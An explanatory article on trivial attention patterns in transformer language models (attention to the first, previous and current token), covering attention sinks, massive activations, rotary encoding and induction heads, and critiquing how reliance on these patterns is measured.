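# Trivial attention patterns in transformers: attention to the first token, the previous token and the token itself, and how reliance on them is measured

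## What an attention pattern is and when it is called trivial

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. Each layer revises these vectors, and the model uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every token that might come next. Within a layer, units called attention heads carry information from one token's vector to another's. For each token, a head computes a set of weights over the tokens it can draw on. The table of all these weights for a given text is the head's attention matrix, and the arrangement of the large weights in it is the attention pattern. In this literature, attending to a token means only giving it a large weight.

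Many attention patterns have little to do with what the text is about. Some heads put nearly all their weight on the first token, whatever it is. Others put it on the previous token or on the current token itself. Some researchers call these patterns trivial, score how closely a model's attention follows them, and interpret a lower score as a sign of better language processing. Whether that interpretation is right depends on what an attention matrix records and leaves out.

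### The arithmetic of one head

Write $x_i$ for the vector of the token at position $i$. A head has learned matrices that turn each such vector into a query $q_i = x_i W_Q$, a key $k_i = x_i W_K$ and a value $v_i = x_i W_V$. Queries and keys settle where the weight goes; values are the content that the head copies. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set it out, the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is in essence

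$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})} \qquad (j \le i)$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key. The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is large when the two vectors are long and point in similar directions. The function as a whole is the softmax: it makes every score positive and divides by the total. Suppose the third token of a text has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the first, second and third tokens. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the weights come out at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

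The weights in every row of an attention matrix sum to one, so a head must distribute its full weight even when no available token is useful. This is part of the reason so much of the weight goes to the first token.

The sum in the formula stops at position $i$ because of the causal mask. A language model is trained to predict the next token, so it must not see that token in advance. The mask adds minus infinity to the score of every later position (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024, *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*). The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so every weight above the diagonal of the matrix is zero. The first token can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is always 1.

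The head then averages the values using these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds it to the vector that was already there. With several heads $h$ in a layer:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} a^h_{ij} \, v^h_j W^h_O$$

A feed-forward network, which works on each token separately, then adds its own output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth it is the sum of the token's original vector and everything earlier layers have added, so a head with a tiny output barely changes it.

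The same paper distinguishes the tokens a head draws on from the content it moves. The attention matrix shows only how much weight each token gets, so two heads with identical attention matrices can do entirely different things. The size of a token's contribution also depends on its value vector. A weight of 0.9 on a value vector of length 0.01 contributes a vector of length 0.009, while a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 1 contributes a vector of length 0.1, more than ten times as long.

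### Three matrices for one sentence

The matrices below show three idealised heads for the sentence "Could humans live on Mars some day?" For simplicity, each of the seven words counts as one token and the question mark is left out. Each row lists the attention weights from one word to every word in the sentence, with columns in sentence order. A dot means zero.

```
          first word       previous word    the word itself
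Could     1 . . . . . .    1 . . . . . .    1 . . . . . .
humans    1 . . . . . .    1 . . . . . .    . 1 . . . . .
live      1 . . . . . .    . 1 . . . . .    . . 1 . . . .
on        1 . . . . . .    . . 1 . . . .    . . . 1 . . .
Mars      1 . . . . . .    . . . 1 . . .    . . . . 1 . .
some      1 . . . . . .    . . . . 1 . .    . . . . . 1 .
day       1 . . . . . .    . . . . . 1 .    . . . . . . 1
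```

Attention to the first word makes a vertical stripe, attention to the word itself a diagonal, and attention to the previous word a diagonal one step lower. These patterns overlap in the top corner because the word before "humans" is also the first word.

Now compare a head that depends on content. Ferrando and colleagues describe syntactic heads, which attend to words that stand in a grammatical relation to the current one. A head that ties words to the verb, and the verb to its subject, might have weights like these (the numbers are invented):

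```
          Could  humans  live   on    Mars   some   day
Could      1.0     .      .      .     .      .      .
humans     0.5    0.5     .      .     .      .      .
live       0.1    0.8    0.1     .     .      .      .
on         0.1    0.1    0.7    0.1    .      .      .
Mars        .     0.1    0.8    0.1    .      .      .
some       0.2    0.2    0.2    0.2   0.1    0.1     .
day         .     0.1    0.7     .    0.1    0.1     .
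```

Reordering the sentence to "Could humans some day live on Mars?" leaves the three idealised matrices unchanged but changes the syntactic head's matrix. The weight from "Mars" to "live" moves from the third column to the fifth, and the verb's weight on "humans" is now on a token three places back. "Day" can no longer attend to "live", because the verb now comes later and is masked.

A trivial pattern is one that a person could write down from token positions alone, without seeing the text. In symbols, $a_{ij}$ depends only on $i$ and $j$. In the first-token, previous-token and same-token patterns, it is 1 if $j = 1$, $j = i - 1$ or $j = i$ respectively, and 0 otherwise. Many other patterns meet this definition, such as attention to the token two places back or equal weight on every token so far, but researchers have singled out the three above.

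Neighbouring words in English are often grammatically related, so in the example, the syntactic head's large weights from "live" to "humans" and from "on" to "live" are in the same cells where the previous-word pattern has 1s. A single matrix is not enough to tell whether a weight is due to the position or the word.

### Who calls them trivial, and why

The term comes from *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* by Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023), who compared attention in LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta, with the eye movements of people reading the same sentences. They called the three patterns "trivial, context-free" because they "contain no linguistic or factual information". To measure "trivial pattern reliance", they marked the patterns in tables of ones and zeros and regressed the models' attention weights on those tables.

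In 2025 Gao, Ma and colleagues gave a different reason in a revised study, *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing in the human brain*. They called the same tendencies trivial "because these behaviors are exhibited by all LLMs", which in their view makes them irrelevant to how model size or further training affects a model's match with the brain. The paper's results section lists all three patterns as trivial, but one sentence in its methods section applies the word only to attention to the previous and the current word.

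The word "trivial" is stronger than either reason justifies. The matrices contain no linguistic information, since anyone can fill them in without reading the sentence, but they only show where the attention weight goes. A head that follows the previous-word pattern copies information about "on" into the vector for "Mars", and that information can be linguistic.

The argument from universality has a different weakness, which is that every model can show a pattern without showing it to the same degree. The 2025 paper itself reports that the regression score falls as the LLaMA models get larger. The pattern is also not quite universal. Gu and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters with a form of attention whose weights need not sum to one, and found that attention did not concentrate on the first token.

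### Four things that are easy to confuse

The term "trivial pattern" describes a table of attention weights. A positional head is an attention head whose weights go mostly to a fixed relative position, whatever the text. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a lot of attention weight although its content matters little. A head is inactive on a given input if its output is so small, or so little used, that removing the head changes almost nothing.

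These four properties are easy to confuse because they often occur together, but each can occur without the others. If a head puts all its weight on a first token whose value vector is close to zero, its matrix is trivial, the token is a sink and the head is inactive. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) removed single heads from Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Removing the heads with the most weight on the start of the text consistently made very little difference.

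A head's attention matrix can be trivial even when the head is not positional. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe and to the start of the text otherwise. On a passage without apostrophes, its matrix would be close to a pure first-token stripe, even though the head's attention depends on the content of the previous token.

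A positional head can be active and need not involve a sink. Elhage and colleagues found a head in a one-layer model that attends to either the current or the previous token. In this pattern, each token receives attention from at most two positions, so there is no sink. Ferrando and colleagues cite evidence that known mechanisms in GPT-2 small depend on heads that attend to the previous token.

Position alone does not always determine where sinks occur, because some depend on which tokens the text contains. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, note that delimiters and words such as "and" and "of" can act as sinks. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, gave the model OLMo the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." and found that a full stop became a sink alongside the first token.

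Even the sink on the first token depends on more than position. Gu and colleagues counted the heads that give the first token an average weight above 0.3. In LLaMA3-8B, 99% of heads did so on ordinary text, 91% on random tokens, and none on a single token repeated throughout. They prove that in models of this design repeated tokens all have the same internal vectors, so nothing distinguishes the first one and the weight spreads out.

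A head with an attention sink is not always inactive. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) defines a sink by its attention weights alone, as a position that receives at least $1 - \epsilon$ of the weight from every token in some set, and then examines what the head adds to the residual stream. The experiments used only image transformers, and they found two groups of heads with similar stripes in the attention matrix. In one group, the sink's value vector was less than a fifth of the usual length, so the head added next to nothing. In the other, the value vector had its normal length, and the head added nearly the same substantial vector to every position, which the paper calls broadcasting. How common broadcasting is in language models is an open question.

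A head can also be inactive without an attention sink if it spreads its weight over many tokens that all have tiny value vectors. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that searching for heads with heavy weight on the first token misses more than half of the heads a model can do without.

Whether a head is inactive also depends on the input. Guo and colleagues identified a head in Llama 2 7B that attends to the start of the text on Wikipedia articles and to other tokens on computer code. Removing it hardly affects the model's performance on the articles but clearly worsens it on code.

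### The first word and the start token

So far, "first token" has meant either the first token of the text or a special start token that many models place before it. The start token is often written `<s>` or BOS (for "beginning of sequence") and has no meaning of its own. When it is present, "Could" is the second token.

Whether the sink forms on the special start token or on whatever token comes first depends on training. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters in several ways and applied the same count as Gu and colleagues. In models trained without a start token, about 65% of heads still formed a sink on whatever token came first. In models trained with a start token always in first place, 91% of heads formed a sink on it. When the researchers then removed the start token, so that an ordinary token came first, the figure fell to 0.05% and the models' prediction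 loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56.

Some recent designs add a learned parameter to the softmax so that surplus attention weight can go there instead of to a token in the text. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports that the first token in DeepSeek-V4 can still receive substantial weight.

This distinction matters a great deal for the trivial patterns. Gao and colleagues gave the models one sentence at a time and, in both studies, deleted the start token from the attention matrices. They explain in the 2023 paper that the human readers never saw this token. The "first word" in their tables is therefore "Could", the second token that LLaMA received. Suppose that in some head the attention weights from "live" are 0.80 to the start token, 0.05 to "Could", 0.10 to "humans" and 0.05 to itself. After the deletion, only the last three weights remain, and the row no longer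 includes its largest trivial attention weight. The deleted share can be very large. Barbero and colleagues report that in the biggest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, almost 80% of all attention on a typical prompt goes to the start token.

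## How heads come to attend to the previous token or to the token itself

The score behind an attention weight is the dot product of a query and a key, a formula that doesn't include the tokens' positions. Two copies of "Mars" with the same vector would get the same score from a given query, even if one were one token back and the other fifty. A head therefore needs information about position to attend to the previous token. GPT-2 (2019) adds a position vector to each token's vector before the first layer. Many newer models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, instead rotate the queries and keys based on their tokens' positions.

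### Position vectors in GPT-2

The vector that enters GPT-2's first layer at position $i$ is $x_i = e_i + p_i$, where the token vector $e_i$ depends only on the token and the position vector $p_i$ only on the position. The model learns both vectors in training.

Elhage and colleagues explain how such vectors can single out a fixed distance. Suppose that two entries of the position vector trace a circle as the position increases, so that $p_i = (\cos \omega i, \sin \omega i)$. Moving one token along the text is then a rotation by the angle $\omega$, and a matrix can perform a rotation. If the query matrix turns $p_i$ back by one step and the key matrix leaves $p_j$ alone, their dot product is

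$$\cos \omega(i-1) \cos \omega j + \sin \omega(i-1) \sin \omega j = \cos \omega(i - 1 - j)$$

which is largest when $j = i - 1$, at the previous token.

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, examined what the smallest GPT-2 learned, mostly from its weights alone. They substituted $e + p$ into the formula for a first-layer score and multiplied it out. Apart from a normalising factor, the score is

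$$e_i W e_j^\top + p_i W p_j^\top + e_i W p_j^\top + p_i W e_j^\top + b\, e_j^\top + b\, p_j^\top$$

where $W$ combines the query and key matrices and $b$ comes from a constant that GPT-2 adds to every query. The term $e_i W e_j^\top$ compares two tokens regardless of position, and $p_i W p_j^\top$ compares two positions regardless of the tokens.

In the heads described in detail, the term $b\,p_j^\top$ rises almost steadily with $j$, so later positions score higher. The causal mask hides everything after the current token, so the nearest visible tokens have the highest scores. The term $p_i W p_j^\top$ is wavy but also generally gives higher scores to nearby positions. In head 7, these two terms were enough to approximate the average attention weights on real web text.

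A head that prefers nearby tokens can attend mostly to the previous token if it also lowers the score of the current one. Suppose a head is processing "Mars" in "Could humans live on Mars some day?", and its scores rise by 1 per word, from 1 for "Could" to 5 for "Mars". The softmax gives a weight of 0.64 to "Mars" and 0.23 to "on". If the head also penalises any token whose vector matches the current one, and this subtracts 4 from the score of "Mars", the weight on "on" rises to 0.62 and the weight on "Mars" falls to 0.03. Several heads in the second to fourth layers of GPT-2 small attend to the previous token in this way, and a head in the fifth layer uses their output to do so much more sharply.

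The effects of position and content on attention multiply, because their scores are added inside an exponential. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2*, an article on the forum LessWrong, therefore splits each attention weight into a position factor and a content factor. The position factor gives the pattern that the head would show if every token were identical. *Positional kernels of attention heads*, on the same forum, sorts these position patterns into three kinds and finds that they depend only weakly on the current token.

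The content factor can still override the position factor. If position alone would give the previous token three times the weight of the token before it, a content factor four times as large for the earlier token reverses the order. Kamoda and colleagues found that the term $b\,e_j^\top$, which depends only on the token being read, has a large effect on the attention weights. In head 7 this term is higher for rarer tokens (correlation with token frequency −0.68), so the head gives more weight to tokens that are both close and uncommon.

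### Rotary position encoding

Rotary position encoding, or RoPE, adds nothing to the token vectors. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats every pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. In the standard version, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per token and the slowest by about a ten-thousandth of a radian. For a pair that turns by $g$ radians per token, the contribution to the score is

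$$|q|\,|k| \cos(\varphi + (j - i)\,g)$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle from the query to the key before either is turned. Only the distance $j - i$ enters the formula, so the same arrangement works anywhere in the text.

Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, show how to build a positional head from this. All tokens share one query vector and one key vector. If the query and key are equal, $\varphi = 0$ and the score peaks at the token itself. If the key starts one rotation step ahead of the query, $\varphi = g$ and the score peaks at the previous token, $j = i - 1$.

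The speed of rotation determines how sharp the peak is. In the "Mars" example, with $|q|\,|k| = 10$ and a head that uses only the fastest pair, the score is 10 for "on", 5.4 for both "live" and "Mars", and negative for the first two words, so "on" receives 98% of the weight. With the slowest pair, all five scores are practically 10 and each word receives a fifth of the weight. In longer texts, the fastest pair would also give a score of 9.6 to the token six places before "on", because six radians is almost a full turn. Pairs that turn at other speeds can separate that token from "on".

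Barbero and colleagues prove that, for any fixed text length, a head with long enough vectors can put a weight as close to 1 as desired on the chosen token. They also prove that a single head without position encoding cannot do this. If a text is a start token followed by the same word twice, the two copies have identical keys, so neither can receive more than half of the weight. The second proof does not cover models with several layers, which can recover position from the causal mask.

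Gemma 7B appears to have learned something close to this construction. In its first layer, head 5 attends to the current token and head 8 to the previous one. Both rely on the fastest pairs, while most of the model's heads rely mainly on the slow ones. On a short test text, head 8's scores ranged from 13.7 to 35.3 for the previous token and from −1.6 to 5.2 for the current token. The smallest gap at any position was 10.6, which the softmax turns into a ratio of about 40,000 to 1 between the attention weights. The paper also reports a same-token head in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

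It is less clear how much a model needs the fastest pairs. Barbero and colleagues trained versions of Gemma 2B on Wikipedia. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 4.86 without position encoding and 4.46 with RoPE. Removing the rotation from the fastest quarter of the pairs also gave 4.46, although the fastest remaining pair then turned by only about a tenth of a radian per token. The paper does not report whether those models still formed sharp previous-token heads.

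### Joining the pieces of split words

One use of attention to the previous token is to combine the pieces of a split word. GPT-2's tokenizer has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and splits words outside it into pieces, so "sapiens" becomes "sap" and "iens". Neither piece means much alone, so some early part of the model has to combine them.

Kamoda and colleagues found signs of this in head 7. With "iens" as the current token, they computed the term $e_i W e_j^\top$ for every token in the vocabulary. "sap" had the highest value, followed by "Al", which makes "Aliens". With "Jackson" as the current token, the top five were all versions of "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". They then tested how well each head's term picks out the tokens that often come before a given token in web text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 7 scored 0.88, the highest of the 12 heads in the layer.

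This head's position terms favour nearby tokens, and its token term favours tokens that form a word or name with the current one. When "iens" attends to "sap", the weight on the previous token therefore depends partly on which tokens they are. The analysis covers only where the head attends, not what it then copies or how the model avoids joining neighbouring tokens that are already whole words.

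### The first step of an induction head

Previous-token heads are also the first half of a circuit that lets a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the same text. The second half is an induction head. Elhage and colleagues worked out this circuit in a two-layer model whose layers contain only attention heads.

In the text "Olympus Mons is tall. Olympus", where each word and the full stop is one token, a good prediction for the next token is "Mons". The current token is the second "Olympus", and the model has to find what followed the first one. A head that only matched "Olympus" with "Olympus" would attend to the first "Olympus", one token before "Mons".

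In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the vector of the token after it:

```
position   token      copied from the previous token
1          Olympus    (nothing before it)
2          Mons       Olympus
3          is         Mons
4          tall       is
5          .          tall
6          Olympus    .
```

In the second layer, the induction head computes its query at position 6 from the token there, "Olympus", and its keys from the copied information in the right-hand column. The query matches the key at position 2, so the head puts most of its attention weight on "Mons". The value vector at position 2 encodes "Mons" itself, and the head's output raises the probability of "Mons" as the next token.

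When Elhage and colleagues ran their model on random tokens repeated three times, the induction heads still attended to the right positions, so the circuit does not depend on the meaning of the text. When the current token has not occurred before, these heads attend to the start token and contribute almost nothing.

The paper describes the induction heads in that model as "totally reliant on a previous token head", but a correction to it notes that two of them also used a head that attends to the last several tokens. Models that add position vectors to their token vectors have a second way of building the induction circuit.

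An intervention in GPT-2 small shows directly that the information a previous-token head passes on can steer the model's prediction. Given a prompt that called for repeating the word after "ninja", the model predicted "turtle" with 99% probability. When the sharp previous-token head in the fifth layer was redirected to mark "pirate" instead of "turtle" as the word after "ninja", and its output was doubled, the model predicted "pirate" with 65% probability and "turtle" with 26%. Because the test used a single prompt and amplified the head, it doesn't show how much copying would survive if the head were missing.

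Ablation, removing or overwriting part of a model to see what depends on it, has given clearer results for induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the output of all induction heads to zero while models predicted artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. A model with 3 billion stayed above chance but did much worse, while removing equal numbers of other heads did little harm. These tests give only indirect evidence about previous-token heads. If induction heads are necessary for the task and depend on previous-token heads, removing previous-token heads should also hurt performance.

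That inference is weaker where a model has several ways to reach the same answer. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed only the strongest induction head from each of several small models and measured copying. The effect was significant in three of them, and weak or absent in the GPT-2 family. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) separates heads that copy exact tokens from heads that copy meanings. Removing the token-copying heads from Llama 2 7B did not affect its accuracy at supplying synonyms for a list of words, though that accuracy was already low.

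How important a head looks also depends on the score used. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that removing most other heads appears to increase in-context learning, the improvement in prediction that comes from earlier text. The paper attributes this to ordinary prediction getting worse, which leaves more tokens that copying can help predict. A previous-token head that also helps with ordinary prediction could therefore look less important on such a score than it is.

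### What attention to the token itself can add

A head that puts all its attention on the current token adds $x_i W_V W_O$ to a residual stream that already contains $x_i$, and it brings in nothing from other positions. Barbero and colleagues compare such heads to the residual connection, which carries each vector forward unchanged. They do not determine why Gemma learned these heads, but suggest that the heads may be a training "bug".

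The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ can still change the vector, so the output is not a plain copy. They can strengthen some of the vector's contents, move information to entries that later layers use, or cancel information. If their product reverses a direction in the vector, adding the output to the residual stream subtracts the part of the vector along that direction. Elhage and colleagues found heads that mostly attend to the current token and have this reversing property, and suggest that these heads may delete information the model no longer needs.

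A same-token head can also transform information that came from other tokens. In the first layer, the vector for "Mars" holds only the token and its position, but twenty layers later it may also hold information that earlier heads copied from "live" and "humans".

The feed-forward network does similar work on each token separately, so the two may overlap. Zhai (2026), in *Exclusive Self Attention*, found that in a model with 1.3 billion parameters the output of attention tends to point in the same direction as the current token's own value vector. This happens partly because tokens give themselves a lot of weight and partly because the value vectors of different tokens resemble each other. Zhai then trained models in which each head removes that direction from its output:

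$$z_i = y_i - \frac{y_i \cdot v_i}{|v_i|^2}\, v_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the usual weighted average of the values. If $y_i = 0.6\,v_i + 0.4\,v_j$ and $v_i$ and $v_j$ are at right angles, only $0.4\,v_j$ remains. Prediction loss fell at all three model sizes tested. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 53.2% to 53.5% in the smallest model (0.7 billion parameters) and from 58.1% to 59.4% in the largest (2.7 billion).

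These results suggest that models can do without much of what same-token attention normally adds. In Zhai's design, weight on the current token affects the output only by reducing the weight left for other tokens, so a head can put surplus weight there, much as heads in other models put it on the first token. The results therefore do not show that a better model attends less to the current token, since a model with this design could predict better and still have a stronger diagonal in its attention matrices.

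A strong diagonal in the attention matrix can come from matching tokens rather than from position. In GPT-2's first layer, head 1 attends mostly to the current token. Kamoda and colleagues trace this to the term of the attention score that compares tokens, which is highest when the two are identical. That term would also be high for an earlier copy of the same word. In a sentence without repeated words, the attention matrix looks the same for this head as for one that follows position alone.

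### Are these patterns trivial?

A referee of the 2025 study by Gao and colleagues accepted that attention to the first token might be uninterpretable, but asked why attention to the previous or current word should count as trivial. The referee added that the problem might be using attention weights to predict brain activity at all.

Gao and colleagues replied that all large language models show these patterns, and they give the same reason in the published article. There they also argue that the patterns do not reflect human cognitive processes, because similar patterns did not appear in human eye movements.

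The reply explains why one might set aside whatever all models share before comparing them, but it does not answer the referee's question, because a shared behaviour can be essential. Any model that reads split words has to join them, and any model that continues a repeated phrase has to record which token followed which. If previous-token heads do this work, we should expect to find them in every model, and their presence there is not evidence that they are unimportant.

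The comparison with readers does not settle the matter either. The study's eye-movement analysis counts only jumps back to earlier words, so it does not measure a word's relation to itself. It can also miss links between adjacent words, because a person who has just read "on" does not need to look back at it to connect it with "Mars".

The referee's objection holds for the previous word. The case is more mixed for the current word, since attention from a token to itself moves nothing between tokens and Zhai's models did better without much of its output. But the study's matrices show attention between words, so when a word is split into several tokens, attention between those tokens counts as the word attending to itself. Gao and colleagues merge the pieces of a split word by summing the attention weights to those pieces and averaging the weights from them. If "sap" attends to itself with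 a weight of 0.3, and "iens" attends to "sap" with a weight of 0.6 and to itself with 0.1, then the merged word "sapiens" has a weight of 0.5 on itself, of which 0.3 comes from "iens" attending to "sap".

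## How heads come to attend to the first token

Attention to the first token is harder to explain than attention to the previous token, which is plausibly useful because neighbouring tokens often belong together. The first word of a text seldom matters to a word hundreds of tokens later, and a start token has no meaning. But models depend heavily on the first token, as researchers discovered when they tried to save memory by dropping it.

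### The discovery of the attention sink

A language model generating text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it does not have to recompute them. This memory grows with the text, and a simple way to limit it is to keep only those of the most recent tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that the model's predictions collapse once the first token is dropped.

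"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" tested Llama 2 13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. When the model kept only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, its perplexity was 5,158, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 5,158 equally likely tokens. When it kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, its perplexity was 5.40. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks raised it only to 5.60, so their content hardly mattered.

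The collapse occurs because the softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its weight to the first token and shares the other 0.2 among recent tokens. If the first token is removed, each remaining weight grows fivefold, and the head adds much more content from the recent tokens to its output. In Llama 2 7B, Xiao and colleagues saw heavy attention to the first token everywhere except in the first two layers, so removing it disturbs most of the network.

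The effect was smaller in other models. On a longer set of books, dropping the first tokens raised perplexity from about 12 to 18 in Falcon 7B and from about 15 to 460 in MPT 7B, and keeping a single first token reversed the increase in both. Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 3,360 with no first token, 11.9 with one and 9.6 with four. The paper attributes the need for several tokens to the lack of a consistent first token in training. Llama 2's developers added start tokens before they cut the text into training chunks, so most chunks began with an arbitrary token. The researchers tested this explanation by training models with 160 million parameters. When every training sample began with the same learned token, keeping that one token was enough.

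The StreamingLLM method permanently keeps the first four tokens in memory, along with a moving window of recent ones, and numbers positions by place in memory instead of place in the text. It kept predictions stable over four million tokens and ran up to 22 times faster than recomputing the window at every step. The model still cannot use text that has left the window. According to MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, software libraries from Hugging Face and NVIDIA and open-weight models from OpenAI now include the mechanism.

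### How the first token comes to stand out

Unlike later tokens, the first token can attend only to itself because of the causal mask, so in every layer the attention heads apply the same fixed matrices to its vector, whatever text follows. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced the consequences of this in Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*.

In the early layers, these fixed matrices turn the first token's vector towards a particular direction $s$. An early feed-forward block responds very strongly to that direction. For a few entries $k$ of the vector, the block's output is approximately

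$$F(h)_k \approx \lambda_k \, (s \cdot h)^2$$

where $h$ is the block's input and $\lambda_k$ is a very large constant. Because of the square, doubling the input's component along $s$ quadruples the output. Most tokens have almost no component along $s$ and get almost nothing. The first token gets a few entries that can be thousands of times larger than normal, which researchers call massive activations.

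In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward block of the second layer produces the massive activations. They persist because later layers only add to the residual stream, and the values they add to the entries that hold them are a hundred to a thousand times smaller. The feed-forward block of the 31st layer, the second-to-last, cancels the massive activations by adding values of opposite sign.

When Sun and colleagues put each token of the vocabulary in first place, more than 98% developed massive activations in all seven models they tested, and the same tokens rarely did so in later positions. The exceptions were mainly rare, barely trained characters. Full stops and line breaks can develop massive activations in a similar way. In some early heads, they attend mostly to themselves regardless of what came before, so their vectors undergo much the same transformation as the first token's. This would explain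 why sinks also form on full stops in the middle of a text.

Massive activations do not produce a large attention score directly, because the model rescales each vector to a standard length before computing queries, keys and values. The rescaling does make such vectors nearly identical. Take two vectors with four entries, of which the last is massive:

```
before rescaling          after rescaling
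( 1, -1, 2, 1000)         ( 0.002, -0.002, 0.004, 2.000)
(-2,  1, 0, 1000)         (-0.004,  0.002, 0.000, 2.000)
```

The first three entries, where the tokens differed, are now close to zero. Every sink token therefore enters the attention heads as nearly the same vector and has nearly the same key in a given head. The head can learn queries that point towards this key. No sink forms in heads whose queries point elsewhere.

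The key's alignment with the queries matters more than its length. In LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key is much shorter than the average key but lies at a much smaller angle to the queries. With invented numbers, a query of length 10 and a first-token key of length 4 have a dot product of 32 if the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. An ordinary key of length 10 with a cosine of 0.1 has a dot product of only 10 with the same query.

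The first token's value vector is also much shorter than average. Since the rescaled vector is almost the same in every text, the value matrix can map it to nearly zero without losing information about other tokens. A head that attends to the first token then adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Barbero and colleagues found that the value vectors of the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B were shortest at the start token and longest at the apostrophe, so the head changes the residual stream a lot when it finds an apostrophe and hardly at all otherwise.

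### A different route in GPT-2

In GPT-2, different components cause heads to attend to the first token. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) studied the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*. The constant that GPT-2 adds to every query helps some first-layer heads favour nearby tokens, but in most of the deeper layers it strongly favours the first position.

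The first layer's feed-forward block turns the position vector for position 1 into a vector with three entries that are each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. The key matrices of later heads map those entries to a direction close to a constant that is part of every query, so every token gives the first position a high score.

The researchers changed one component at a time while the model processed 300 texts of 40 tokens each: ordinary sentences, mathematics problems and computer code. They measured the average attention weight on position 1 from tokens in the second half of each text, across all heads in layers 4 to 11.

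| Change to the model | Average weight on position 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Erase the first token's own vector, keeping its position vector | 0.561 |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
| Swap the processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Swap the raw position vectors at the same point | 0.557 |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 0.283 |
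| Set the constant in the queries to zero | 0.251 |
| Disconnect the three huge entries from the key matrices | 0.367 |
| Disconnect three random entries | 0.563 |

The identity of the first token doesn't affect the attention sink, but changing the token's position vector nearly eliminates it. The two swaps show that later layers respond to the position signal only after the feed-forward block has processed it. Some of the changes leave more than half of the attention to the first token, so other parts of the model must also contribute.

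Llama models have neither position vectors nor this constant in their queries, so their sinks must arise in another way. Llama models have no sinks when the input is a single token repeated, but Gu and colleagues still found a sink in 62% of GPT-2 XL's heads on such input, presumably because position 1 has its own position vector. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that each of their three components is missing from some other model that has sinks, and conclude that there is no universal circuit.

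### Are massive activations necessary?

Newer experiments by Sun and colleagues weaken the suggestion from earlier studies, as summarised by Barbero and colleagues, that large activations are responsible for sinks. Sun's team trained a series of Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, changing one design choice at a time. In the standard model, the largest activation was 3,818 and 46% of heads had a sink. Rescaling each block's output as well as its input cut the largest activation to 520, but 45% of heads still had a sink. Replacing the usual rescaling with a function applied to each entry separately cut the largest activation to 153, and the share of heads with a sink rose to 61%. Perplexity stayed between 9.8 and 10.1.

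Llama-style models therefore usually use massive activations to make the first token's key easy to match, but they learn another way when the design prevents these activations. In the model with the separate function, the first token was still the sink, and the paper does not explain how. In all these models, the sink is a token that heads can easily find and that adds little when they attend to it.

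### Somewhere to put unused weight

Xiao and colleagues attributed the attention sink to the rule that a head's attention weights must sum to one, even when the head has nothing useful to add. Spreading the weight over ordinary tokens would add an unwanted mixture of their contents to the head's output, while placing it on a token with a tiny value vector adds almost nothing. The first token suits this role because every later token can attend to it.

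Gu and colleagues tested this explanation with Llama-style models of about 60 million parameters. In the standard model, 18% of heads had a sink at their threshold of 0.3. When they replaced the softmax with a sigmoid function, which scores each token independently, the share fell to 0.4%. When they kept the sigmoid but again made the weights sum to one, it rose to 30%. The three models predicted about equally well. This suggests that requiring the weights to sum to one causes the sinks, since the first token and the training text were the same in all three models.

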